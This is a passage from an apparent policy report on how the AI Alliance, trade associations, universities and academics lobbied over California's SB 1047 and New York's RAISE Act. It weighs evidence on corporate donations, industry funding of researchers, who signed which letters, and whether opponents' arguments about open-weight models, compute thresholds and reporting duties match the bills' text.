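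The argument is stronger for a model that a company develops partly in New York but never offers there. The Alliance pointed out that the act had no general exception for research and development or internal use, so a joint project with a New York university could be the only reason such a model came under the act. A company might reasonably move such a project to another state, although the campaign page names no laboratory that planned to do so.

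The act could also have affected universities by discouraging companies from releasing open-weight models. The Alliance argued that developers of open models cannot foresee every misuse, and so could not be sure of complying with the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. If the threat of penalties had led a company to keep its newest model closed, academics could not have studied its weights. This would have affected researchers everywhere, since companies usually release open models worldwide at once. Smaller models below the act's thresholds would have remained available.

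Universities also stood to gain from the act. It would have required large developers to publish safety protocols, which companies otherwise release only by choice, and AI safety researchers could have studied them. A computer scientist who builds on Meta's models and a colleague who studies AI accidents could therefore disagree about the bill.

Universities thus had a real but mostly indirect interest in the RAISE Act, because its effect on them depended on how companies would react. Companies could use that dependence to argue for their own position. The exemption removed the simplest reason for a university to oppose the bill. A university could still have opposed it to protect open research, but only if it decided that this concern outweighed the benefits of more disclosure.

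### Corporate donations and comments to regulators

The best evidence on whether corporate money affects what non-profits say comes from public comments on proposed US federal regulations. Agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments, so researchers can see what each organisation told the government. Bertrand and colleagues linked comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 to tax records of donations by companies' charitable foundations. Their data covered 892 large companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had received such a donation and commented at least once.

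They first asked whether a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after receiving a donation from it. In simplified form, their main equation was:

*C = β₀ + β₁D + pair effect + year effect + error*

Here *C* is 1 if a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule in a given year, and *D* is 1 if the company's foundation gave the non-profit money in that year or the one before. The pair effect accounts for anything constant about the relationship, such as the lasting interest a drug company and a health charity may have in the same rules. The coefficient *β₁* measures whether the pair commented on the same rule more often than usual after a donation.

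In any given year, only 0.175 per cent of all possible pairs of companies and non-profits commented on the same rule. The probability was 0.133 percentage points higher if the company had recently donated to the non-profit, an increase of 76 per cent. The increase fell to 46 per cent when Bertrand and colleagues also allowed for years in which a company or non-profit was unusually active. In this stricter version, donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that the pair simply shared interests throughout the period.

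The researchers next used software to compare the wording of the comments. After a donation, a non-profit's comments were closer to the company's than usual for that pair by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, which is a small and statistically weaker result. Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was, to check whether the two sides were using similar words to argue opposite positions. They found no sign of that, but also no evidence that donations brought the tone of the comments closer together.

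Regulators seemed to pay more attention to companies whose non-profit grantees had also commented. The text agencies wrote to explain their final rules was closer to these companies' comments by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters cited these companies 33 per cent more often. The results did not change after accounting for what the companies spent on lobbying the agency. But companies also talk to regulators in ways that leave no public record, so the study cannot prove that the non-profits' comments caused the extra attention.

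Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. In the first, "comments-for-sale", non-profits change what they say in return for money. In the second, companies fund non-profits that already agree with them so that they will speak up. The timing and wording of the comments fit the first explanation, but the second remains possible if companies time their donations well. Under either explanation, a regulator who doesn't know about the donation may overestimate how much independent support the company has.

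Documents from individual cases give clearer evidence of influence. In 2014, the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of Florida Power and Light, one of its donors. The conference's director later said that it had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to an anti-obesity group run by a University of Colorado professor. Emails show that a Coca-Cola executive edited the group's mission statement and was involved in choosing its leaders.

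Donors may also support academic work because they already agree with the conclusions it is likely to reach. In a leaked 1994 budget, the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charity, justified a grant to the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis partly by saying that the centre's approach would lead to "more cost-effective laws and regulations". This shows what Mobil hoped to gain, but not that the centre changed its research to please Mobil.

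Most corporate charitable giving probably has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 per cent of charitable giving by large US companies' foundations may be politically motivated. That amount is still 2.5 times what the companies gave through their political action committees, which fund election campaigns.

The findings from *Hall of Mirrors* apply only partly to universities in the AI Alliance. The study covered federal agencies, and state legislators receive information in other ways. It also measured what non-profits said in their own comments, while the Alliance comments in its own name and its members need not say anything. Non-profits that do research were also less likely than others to start commenting after a donation, although this difference was barely statistically significant at best. If it is real, universities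 may be harder to influence than the average non-profit.

### Industry money in university research

Abdalla and Abdalla measured how many academics have financial ties to technology companies by examining the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including IBM and Facebook (now Meta), and then for earlier jobs or student funding.

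Gnewuch and Ruas instead counted funding for individual papers by searching the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

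| Study | Group | Type of tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding | Direct grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 148 professors with a known history | Any grant, student funding or job | 84% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2018–2022 | Industry funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 papers on social media | At least one author with a recent tie | 49% |
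| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 1,210 authors of those papers | Any tie found | 21% |

The shares differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. A professor who received one grant from Google fifteen years ago counts in the first row, but none of that professor's later papers would count in the third. A paper with ten authors counts in the fourth row if only one of them has a tie, so the share of papers is much higher than the share of authors.

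The 52 per cent figure is also uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding history of 118 of the 267 professors. The true share would be 29 per cent if none of these had received a direct grant, and 73 per cent if all of them had. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the results to all academics.

In newer figures from Gnewuch and Ruas, the share of papers with direct industry funding grew from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about 51 per cent of papers from 2018 to 2022. The industry figures are minimums, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders and free access to a company's computers may not be recorded as funding.

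Ties to industry can affect which questions researchers ask, even if nobody tries to change their answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more industry ties than expected in research on how users share misinformation, and fewer in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies may have steered researchers towards the first topic or simply worked with people who already studied it, but the study could not establish which. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of industry funding and collaboration.

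Disclosure was also poor. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the journals' rules would have covered. Similarly, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Readers may mistake such an article for independent academic advice.

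None of these studies shows that industry money changed an academic's position on an AI safety bill. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, but argue that money and regular contact can affect researchers without it. This is plausible but hard to test. A better test would compare the same academics' positions on AI regulation before and after they received industry money, as *Hall of Mirrors* did for non-profits.

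### Academics with views of their own

Many academics have good reasons, unrelated to corporate funding, to favour open models. These models are cheaper to use, easier to inspect and better suited to experiments that others need to repeat. Even without a grant from Meta, a professor who has always published code and data may oppose a bill that seems to discourage open release, and in that case later funding from Meta would not explain the professor's position.

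Many academics have no obvious industry ties. Nearly half of the professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace had received no direct grant or award from a large technology company. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 39 per cent of papers acknowledged no funding. An academic who opposes a safety bill is therefore not necessarily speaking for a company.

A financial tie also does not determine which side someone takes. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* defines a conflict of interest as something a person can have without acting on it. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 33 of the 42 Berkeley computer science professors whose history they could establish had a past or present tie to large technology companies. Yet Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI supported SB 53, and academics elsewhere signed letters on both sides of the debate over these bills.

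The University of California supported SB 53 too, even though that law protected it less than the RAISE Act protected universities in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the exemption for academic research as one of the few differences in scope between SB 53 and the amended New York act. The university may have cared more about the CalCompute cluster, or thought it was unlikely ever to train a frontier model.

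## Association statements, joint letters and whom they speak for

The AI Alliance issued its statements against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act in its own name, without listing the members that agreed, and no university signed them. Professors and students at several member universities signed letters about SB 1047 as individuals, some supporting the bill and others opposing it.

Organisations that lobby in writing mainly use three kinds of document. An association statement is signed only by the association. A joint letter is signed by several associations, so it shows which groups hold a position but not which of their members do. A sign-on letter lists every person or organisation that endorses it, so a reader can check whether a particular university is on it.

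### Letters to the committees, spring 2024

Lobbyists tend to write to whoever will decide next on a bill. On 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to Thomas Umberg, who chaired the California Senate Judiciary Committee, to oppose SB 1047. One employee, Todd O'Boyle, signed for the association. He complained that developers would be responsible for dangers that emerged only after outsiders modified a model, but he praised the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. On 8 May, the ten business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent their joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

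The AI Alliance came out against the bill the same month in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the development of models. In case they kept the bill's structure, it also asked for three amendments:

- Make the "limited duty exemption" usable for responsible open-source developers. The exemption would have spared models without hazardous capabilities some requirements, such as the ability to shut down every copy, but developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified.
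- For models outside the exemption, limit developers' duties to situations they control.
- Add exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill, so that responsible developers could release them with adequate safeguards.

The Alliance did not promise to drop its opposition in return for these changes, so its position was firmer than the "opposed unless amended" position that some trade associations registered on SB 53 a year later.

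The Alliance cited IBM, Meta, Databricks, Snowflake, ServiceNow and other companies as examples of what its members do with open models, but did not list them as supporters of the statement. It described universities' use of open-source AI for research in one sentence, without naming any university. The same passage mentions NASA, which had worked with IBM on a geospatial model and probably had no position on a Californian bill.

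The Alliance also cited more than 1,200 people who had signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Mozilla published that statement on 31 October 2023 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024), before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. The signatories had endorsed openness as a route to safety, and some of them may well have supported the bill later.

### Letters to the governor and legislative leaders, August and September 2024

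On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, would create "unnecessary risks for both the public and California's economy", according to CalChamber (2024). The same day, four academics wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers in support of the bill. They were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

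On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement against it the next day.

The California Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill at about the same time. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, that the changes had improved the bill but the Assembly should still reject it. They supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. They also wrote that the Science Committee's Democratic staff had advised them, and that these staff regularly consulted people in academia, industry and government. They did not name the academics or report what the academics thought of the bill.

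The best-known joint letter against the bill reached Newsom on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed it. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) gives the date and names the eight groups that signed: Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The signatories included trade associations, regional business groups and think tanks, but neither a university nor the AI Alliance.

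Chamber of Progress states in a disclaimer on its press releases that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for any of them individually. The AI Alliance's statements on SB 1047 have no such disclaimer, although its members needed one at least as much.

Two days later, on 30 August, SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also asked for a veto, in a letter where they described themselves as "representing thousands of companies". That figure describes the size of their memberships and doesn't show how many companies had read the bill or opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom about SB 1047.

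Some of these letters drew on others, so a governor's office that counted letters would have counted some objections several times. The joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) quotes the eight members of Congress. The US Chamber cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna. NetChoice and its co-signatories also told Newsom that "academics from world-leading universities" opposed the bill, citing in a footnote an analysis on the website of Context Fund, one of the co-signatories.

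The AI Alliance did not join any of these letters but issued a second statement of its own, on the "possible veto" of SB 1047. The statement is undated, but its title suggests that the Alliance published it while the bill was on Newsom's desk. The statement refers back to the concerns of May 2024. It ends with "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns" and is signed "The AI Alliance".

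This sentence cannot literally mean that every member was asking for a veto, because the launch members included NASA and the National Science Foundation, federal agencies that do not normally ask a governor to veto a state bill. It is probably a loose way of speaking for the coalition as a whole. But a reader in the governor's office could not tell which members it covered, and universities were among the best-known names. On the AI Alliance's website, a link to the launch announcement directly below the statement lists Cornell, Dartmouth, Yale, Notre Dame and Berkeley among the founding members. It is an ordinary "related article" link that does not present the universities as signatories, though a hurried reader could think they had signed.

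Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Roll Call (2024) described the critics who had urged the veto as an "eclectic mix" that included Google, Mozilla and members of Congress. Lofgren commended the veto the same day and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

### Academics who signed for themselves

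Supporters of SB 1047 also gathered signatures. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* lists 81 people, starting with Russell. The signatories had "differing views about the bill" but agreed that Newsom should sign it. According to a note at the end, they signed in their personal capacities and did not represent any institution. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a separate statement on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Some people who had worked for Meta, a founder of the AI Alliance, therefore publicly disagreed with the coalition.

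Signatories of a page headed *Open Letter* asked Newsom for a veto. The page had 228 entries by mid-September, but at least four people were listed twice, so at most 224 people had signed. Most gave a company as their affiliation, and about twenty gave a university.

Because both letters give affiliations, it is possible to count the signatories from universities that belong to the AI Alliance. Three universities that had belonged since the launch, or whose computing college had in Berkeley's case, appear on both lists:

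| University | Signed for SB 1047 | Signed for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 28 | 4 |
| Cornell | 2 | 1 |
| New York University | 2 | 2 |

The table shows that the academics at these universities who signed disagreed about SB 1047, so an association that claimed to speak for them would have misrepresented some of them whichever side it took. The numbers don't measure how common each view was across the universities. Russell directs a research centre at Berkeley, so word of the supporters' letter probably spread most widely there, and most of the 28 were students, postdoctoral researchers or other staff. Among professors alone, the Berkeley count was four to three.

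Affiliations can also mislead, because signatories choose which one to give. Yann LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Another entry reads "Anthony, Director of AI Open Innovation, IBM", with no mention of the AI Alliance. This is almost certainly Anthony Annunziata, who held that post and later sat on both of the Alliance's boards.

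Trade associations gave academic opponents of SB 1047 a wider audience. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised an article by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that the bill's restrictions would be a "death knell" for open-source work in academia. The chamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) reported that academics at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had signed a statement against the bill. This description is accurate, since the signatories were faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, but a quick reader might think that seven campuses had opposed the bill.

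Another coalition letter on SB 1047, published by R Street Institute, made a broader claim. It listed academia among the "vast majority of stakeholders" that had voiced support for open-source AI. Many academics do support it, including some who favoured the bill. The 81, for example, wrote that many of them worked with open-weight models every day.

### The RAISE Act letters of 2025

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act used the same kinds of document, but less documentation is available. The joint letter on R Street Institute's website went to the majority and minority leaders of both chambers. Eight organisations signed it: Chamber of Progress, SIIA, the Business Software Alliance, CCIA, Engine, NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom. Five of them had also signed the August 2024 joint letter against SB 1047, and a sixth, SIIA, had written a separate letter against that bill the same month.

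The ninth signatory was an individual, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. His affiliation carried a footnote that it was for identification only and did not imply the institute's endorsement. The AI Alliance could have used a similar footnote to separate its position from those of its member universities.

The joint letter is undated, but the signatories were probably responding to an earlier draft of the act, because they objected to yearly independent audits, which the act no longer required when the legislature passed it. They also objected to an exemption for Empire AI, the research computing consortium. They supported the project, but argued that if some models could be exempt, the whole law was unnecessary. The New York universities that stood to gain from Empire AI might not have welcomed that argument, and none of them signed the letter.

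On 10 June 2025, two days before the vote, the AI Alliance wrote separately to Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie and Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins. The AI Alliance (2025) described the senders as "representatives of the open source AI community", a group that included "model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits". It named no academic experts and signed only as "The AI Alliance Association".

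The Alliance did not publicly announce the Association until ten days later, so lawmakers who received the letter could not yet have looked up who governed its signatory. The Association's board was made up of four companies and included no academics.

The Alliance may have used "representatives" to mean that academics belonged to the coalition, which was true, or that they had authorised it to speak for them, which nothing in the letter supports. The rest of the letter is about open-source developers, start-ups and other companies in New York, and does not mention universities, academic research or the act's exemption for it. Academics appear only in the description of the senders, where they make the group sound broader than an industry lobby.

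Unlike the Alliance's statement on SB 1047, the letter proposes no specific amendments. The Alliance told the two leaders that the bill was "not ready to move forward" and offered to keep working with them.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Companies that favour open models sometimes lobby under their own names instead of through an association. On 24 July 2026, for example, a group of 25 companies and other organisations published a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked American policymakers to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They acknowledged that open weights carry risks, but argued that openness also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses.

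According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026), the letter followed a dispute over whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3. The letter did not oppose a particular bill. Press reports mostly credited it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credited Microsoft with organising it.

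The first 25 signatories included IBM, Meta and ServiceNow, three of the four companies on the AI Alliance Association's original board. LeMagIT counted 77 names, and the list had grown to more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). At least nine founding members of the Alliance had signed by then, including AMD, Dell, Hugging Face, Intel, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation.

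Neither the AI Alliance itself nor any university is on Microsoft's list. The groups on it closest to academia are research groups such as EleutherAI and LMSYS. The signatories mentioned universities as one of the groups that could build on open models without paying to train their own.

A university's absence from this list is weak evidence about its opinion. The organisers may have approached only companies and technology groups, and a university may need longer than ten days to approve an institutional signature. Some universities may also have a general policy of not taking sides on federal policy. The Alliance's absence does not suggest disagreement either, since its corporate members had little need for it to sign once they had signed for themselves.

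The list was more informative about the large AI developers. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing on the first day. OpenAI added its name within two days, a change of position that TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* highlighted. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not signed, and Anthropic is also absent from the list of 3 August. Readers could not have seen these differences if an association had published the same text under its own name.

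Even when an organisation signs a letter itself, people inside it may disagree with the letter. LeMagIT reported that Dean Ball, who leads work on future strategy at OpenAI, had warned a week before the letter appeared that open-weight models could harm the economy and become ungovernable after release. OpenAI still signed, and because it is a named signatory, critics can ask it to explain the difference.

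A company probably risks less by signing a general letter in favour of openness than by opposing a safety bill by name. IBM and Meta did not need the Alliance's protection to praise open models.

### What a letter reveals about a member university

How much a letter reveals about a university depends on who signed it:

| Document | Whose agreement it establishes | What follows for a member university |
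|---|---|---|
| Association statement | The association's | It belongs to a group that took this position; its own view is unknown |
| Joint letter from associations | Each association's | The same, and only if its association signed |
| Sign-on letter from organisations | Each listed organisation's | If listed, it agrees; if absent, its view is unknown |
| Sign-on letter from individuals | Each listed person's | Some of its staff or students hold this view |
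| The university's own letter | The office or body that signed | It has taken a position through that office or body |

The University of California's opposition to ACA 6, a proposed constitutional amendment on the labour rights of university employees, is an example of a university speaking for itself. On 5 June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, the university's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, wrote to a state Senate committee about the amendment. The University of California Academic Senate (2024) put "Position: OPPOSE" at the top of its letter, stated on whose behalf it was writing and referred to a separate letter of opposition from the university president's office, so the university's position was clear.

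The University of California opposed ten measures in 2024, none of which reached the governor, according to the *Annual SGR Year-End Briefing* (2024) by its state lobbying office. SB 1047 did reach him, so it cannot have been one of the ten. The university might still have raised concerns about the bill or asked for amendments, because the briefing treats such positions separately from opposition.

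University president Michael Drake wrote to Newsom about AI on 7 August 2024, the day Lofgren and the four academics sent their letters about SB 1047. Drake (2024) offered the university's help in keeping California a leader in responsible AI and did not mention the bill. By then the AI Alliance, whose members included Berkeley's computing college, had opposed SB 1047 outright for about three months. On this evidence, the Alliance took a position on the bill that the college's own university had not.

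Similar checks are harder for private members such as Cornell, Yale and New York University, which may not publish a yearly account of every bill they lobbied on. The Alliance's letters would read the same whether these universities privately supported its position, objected to it or never discussed it.

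## The arguments against the bills, checked against the bills

Opponents of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act made five main arguments. Their argument about open-weight models had a basis in both bills, although the AI Alliance overstated it and California's lawmakers fixed part of the problem in June 2024. They were also partly right that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Their claims about paperwork, jobs and differing state laws were weaker, mainly because the opponents counted companies, workers and economic gains that the bills would barely have affected.

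### Open-weight models and later misuse

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards with a little further training and use it to commit a crime, and the developer may never find out. Opponents argued that if the law holds developers responsible for such crimes, their only safe choice is not to publish. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) predicted that the bill would effectively prohibit the release of adaptable models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) warned Governor Newsom that developers would find the requirements "perhaps impossible" to meet with open-source AI.

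In May 2024, the AI Alliance objected mainly to the shutdown duty and the "limited duty exemption" in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It quoted wording that appears in the bill's 16 April 2024 version.

The April version required developers to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model before they began training it. This meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition did not specify which person. If it meant the developer, the duty covered only the developer's own machines, but if it meant anyone, the developer of an open-weight model would have needed a way to switch off copies on strangers' computers, which is impossible. The Alliance had good reason to object to the clause.

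Lawmakers soon narrowed the shutdown duty. In a June 2024 analysis titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed limiting the duty to derivative models "controlled by a developer" and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". The version of the bill that reached Newsom applied the same limit to the original model, so the duty no longer covered copies that other people had downloaded.

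A developor could claim the limited duty exemption from the shutdown duty and other requirements only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The Alliance complained that developers had to decide this before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called the rule a catch-22, saying a company needed the exemption to train a model but could not judge the model until it was trained.

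Both groups overlooked that the bill also allowed a developer to train the model under the full set of safeguards, test it afterwards and then claim the exemption.

The Alliance's complaint about fine-tuning was stronger. Under the April version, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so a developer would have had to rule out almost anything that skilled outsiders could teach the model.

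The Alliance had asked for an exemption that was easier to obtain. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing, but abolished it. The committee saw little sense in fully exempting some of the largest models from a law about the risks of large models. The NVCA, the trade association of American venture capital investors, still quoted the exemption's April wording in a letter of 6 August (NVCA, 2024), about seven weeks after the committee's analysis.

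The final bill still made developers of open-weight models responsible for some of what other people did with those models. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed to reach the bill's main threshold.

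The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety within that limit. It cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the compute at which the bill would make them, rather than the developer, responsible for the model.

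The final definition of a derivative also contains what looks like a drafting error. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $1,000. Developers could not have relied on this gap, because a court might still have decided that the original model had enabled the harm.

Senator Wiener and his allies in the legislature answered the open-source objection mostly by softening the bill. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required "reasonable care". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The final bill also excluded harms enabled by information that an ordinary person could reasonably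 find elsewhere.

SB 1047 would therefore have stopped a company from publishing an open-weight model only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage once other people had removed its safeguards. The company might still have been able to offer the same model as an online service, where it could block dangerous requests. Supporters could reasonably see this difference as the bill's purpose, since nobody can recall published weights. But a cautious company might also have withheld harmless models because it could not be sure how a court would judge them.

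New York's RAISE Act left developers with similar uncertainty. The text the New York State Senate published in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included making a model available for others to modify or copy. The act did not define "unreasonable", and Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. The attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a court, which limited that discretion, but a company preparing its first release would have had no rulings to guide it.

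The act did limit a developer's responsibility for other people's crimes. If a person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted against the developer only if all three of these conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

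The AI Alliance described these as "untested concepts" in its letter to New York's legislative leaders. They were untested for AI models, but courts have long asked similar questions about defective products. The second condition would have protected developers from liability for unlikely misuse. The third was less helpful to developers of open-weight models, because a prosecutor could argue that keeping the weights private was a security measure that would have prevented the harm.

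The AI Alliance also objected on its campaign page that the act would require developers to monitor how others used their models and report any unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours. The act contained no general duty to monitor. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

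The terms "inadvertent release" and "unauthorized access" did not cover weights that a developer published on purpose and let people download. A developer that learned of a serious attack using its open model might still have had to report it, because malicious use of the weights could count as an incident, but that is a much smaller burden than tracking every copy.

McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reports that Senator Gounardes presented the act as a seatbelt for AI. The comparison fairly answers the general complaint about control, since carmakers must fit seatbelts even though they do not control the driver. It works less well for open-weight models, because a person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone, while a driver who cuts out a seatbelt affects only one car.

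### Training compute as a measure of risk

Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, not what the model can do. The AI Alliance called it a "bad proxy" for risk because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a certain ability halved every year, training a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028 (10^26 / 2^3). The 2028 model would be just as dangerous but fall far below the bills' threshold.

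California's Assembly committee had already conceded much of this criticism in June 2024, when it wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The final SB 1047 therefore required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year from 2027. New York's June 2025 text had no comparable procedure, so the criticism applies more strongly to the RAISE Act.

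The Alliance used the argument that small models can be dangerous to oppose the RAISE Act altogether. But if small models can be dangerous, a compute threshold covers too few models, and lawmakers could respond by extending the law. The Alliance also claimed on its campaign page that the act was far more onerous than any established framework in the world. The European Union was stricter, at least on compute, because its threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's.

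An earlier version of SB 1047 would have measured capability more directly. In April 2024, the bill also covered models trained with less compute if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Regulators would have compared them using common benchmarks. The Alliance criticised these benchmarks as "undefined", and by June the bill no longer included the criterion.

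A year later, the Alliance criticized the RAISE Act for "ignoring model capabilities entirely". This complaint was compatible with the earlier one, because someone can want a capability test and still object to a vague one, but it was inaccurate. Compute and cost determined which companies had to assess their models, and those assessments had to examine what the models could do.

The RAISE Act's rule on knowledge distillation also covered some capable models that needed little compute. The table shows how the June 2025 text applies to a hypothetical laboratory that has spent $150 million on compute to train a frontier model, and to a start-up that has never trained one.

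| Developer | Model | Compute cost | Frontier model? | Must the developer comply for this model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Original, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory | Smaller model distilled from the original | $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory | Another distilled model with similar abilities | $4 million | No | No |
| Start-up | Model distilled from the laboratory's original | $6 million | Yes | No |

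The start-up has no duties because it is not a "large developer", defined as one that has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It would have to train 17 such models at $6 million each to pass that limit.

The AI Alliance's campaign page left out this second test. It said the act applied to any developer that spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. A footnote defined a frontier model but omitted the $100 million requirement for a large developer.

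American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page that urged Governor Hochul to veto the act, went further, claiming that "every startup will eventually be covered". It argued that the $100 million included all of a company's research over its life. The total was cumulative, but it included only the compute for each frontier model's final training run. Salaries, failed experiments and training smaller models did not count. A start-up that never trained a frontier model would never have reached the limit.

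The example also shows where the critics were right. The laboratory could release the $4 million model without following the act's safety rules, even if it was as capable as the $6 million one. A developer could apparently also avoid the rule by distilling twice, because the act covered models distilled from an original frontier model but not those distilled from a distilled model. It is also unclear whether the $5 million included the cost of running the large model to produce training material for the small one.

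The amended act still covers distillation, but a company must also have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large frontier developer, according to National Law Review. The revenue threshold protects start-ups more clearly, but it also gives a small company with a dangerous model fewer duties.

### Reporting duties and paperwork

The AI Alliance called the RAISE Act's safety protocols "busy work" that would distract developers from finding and reducing risks. SIIA had made a more specific argument about SB 1047, that the science of measuring AI risks was still at an early stage. If nobody can measure a risk well, a company can produce a long report that reveals little about it.

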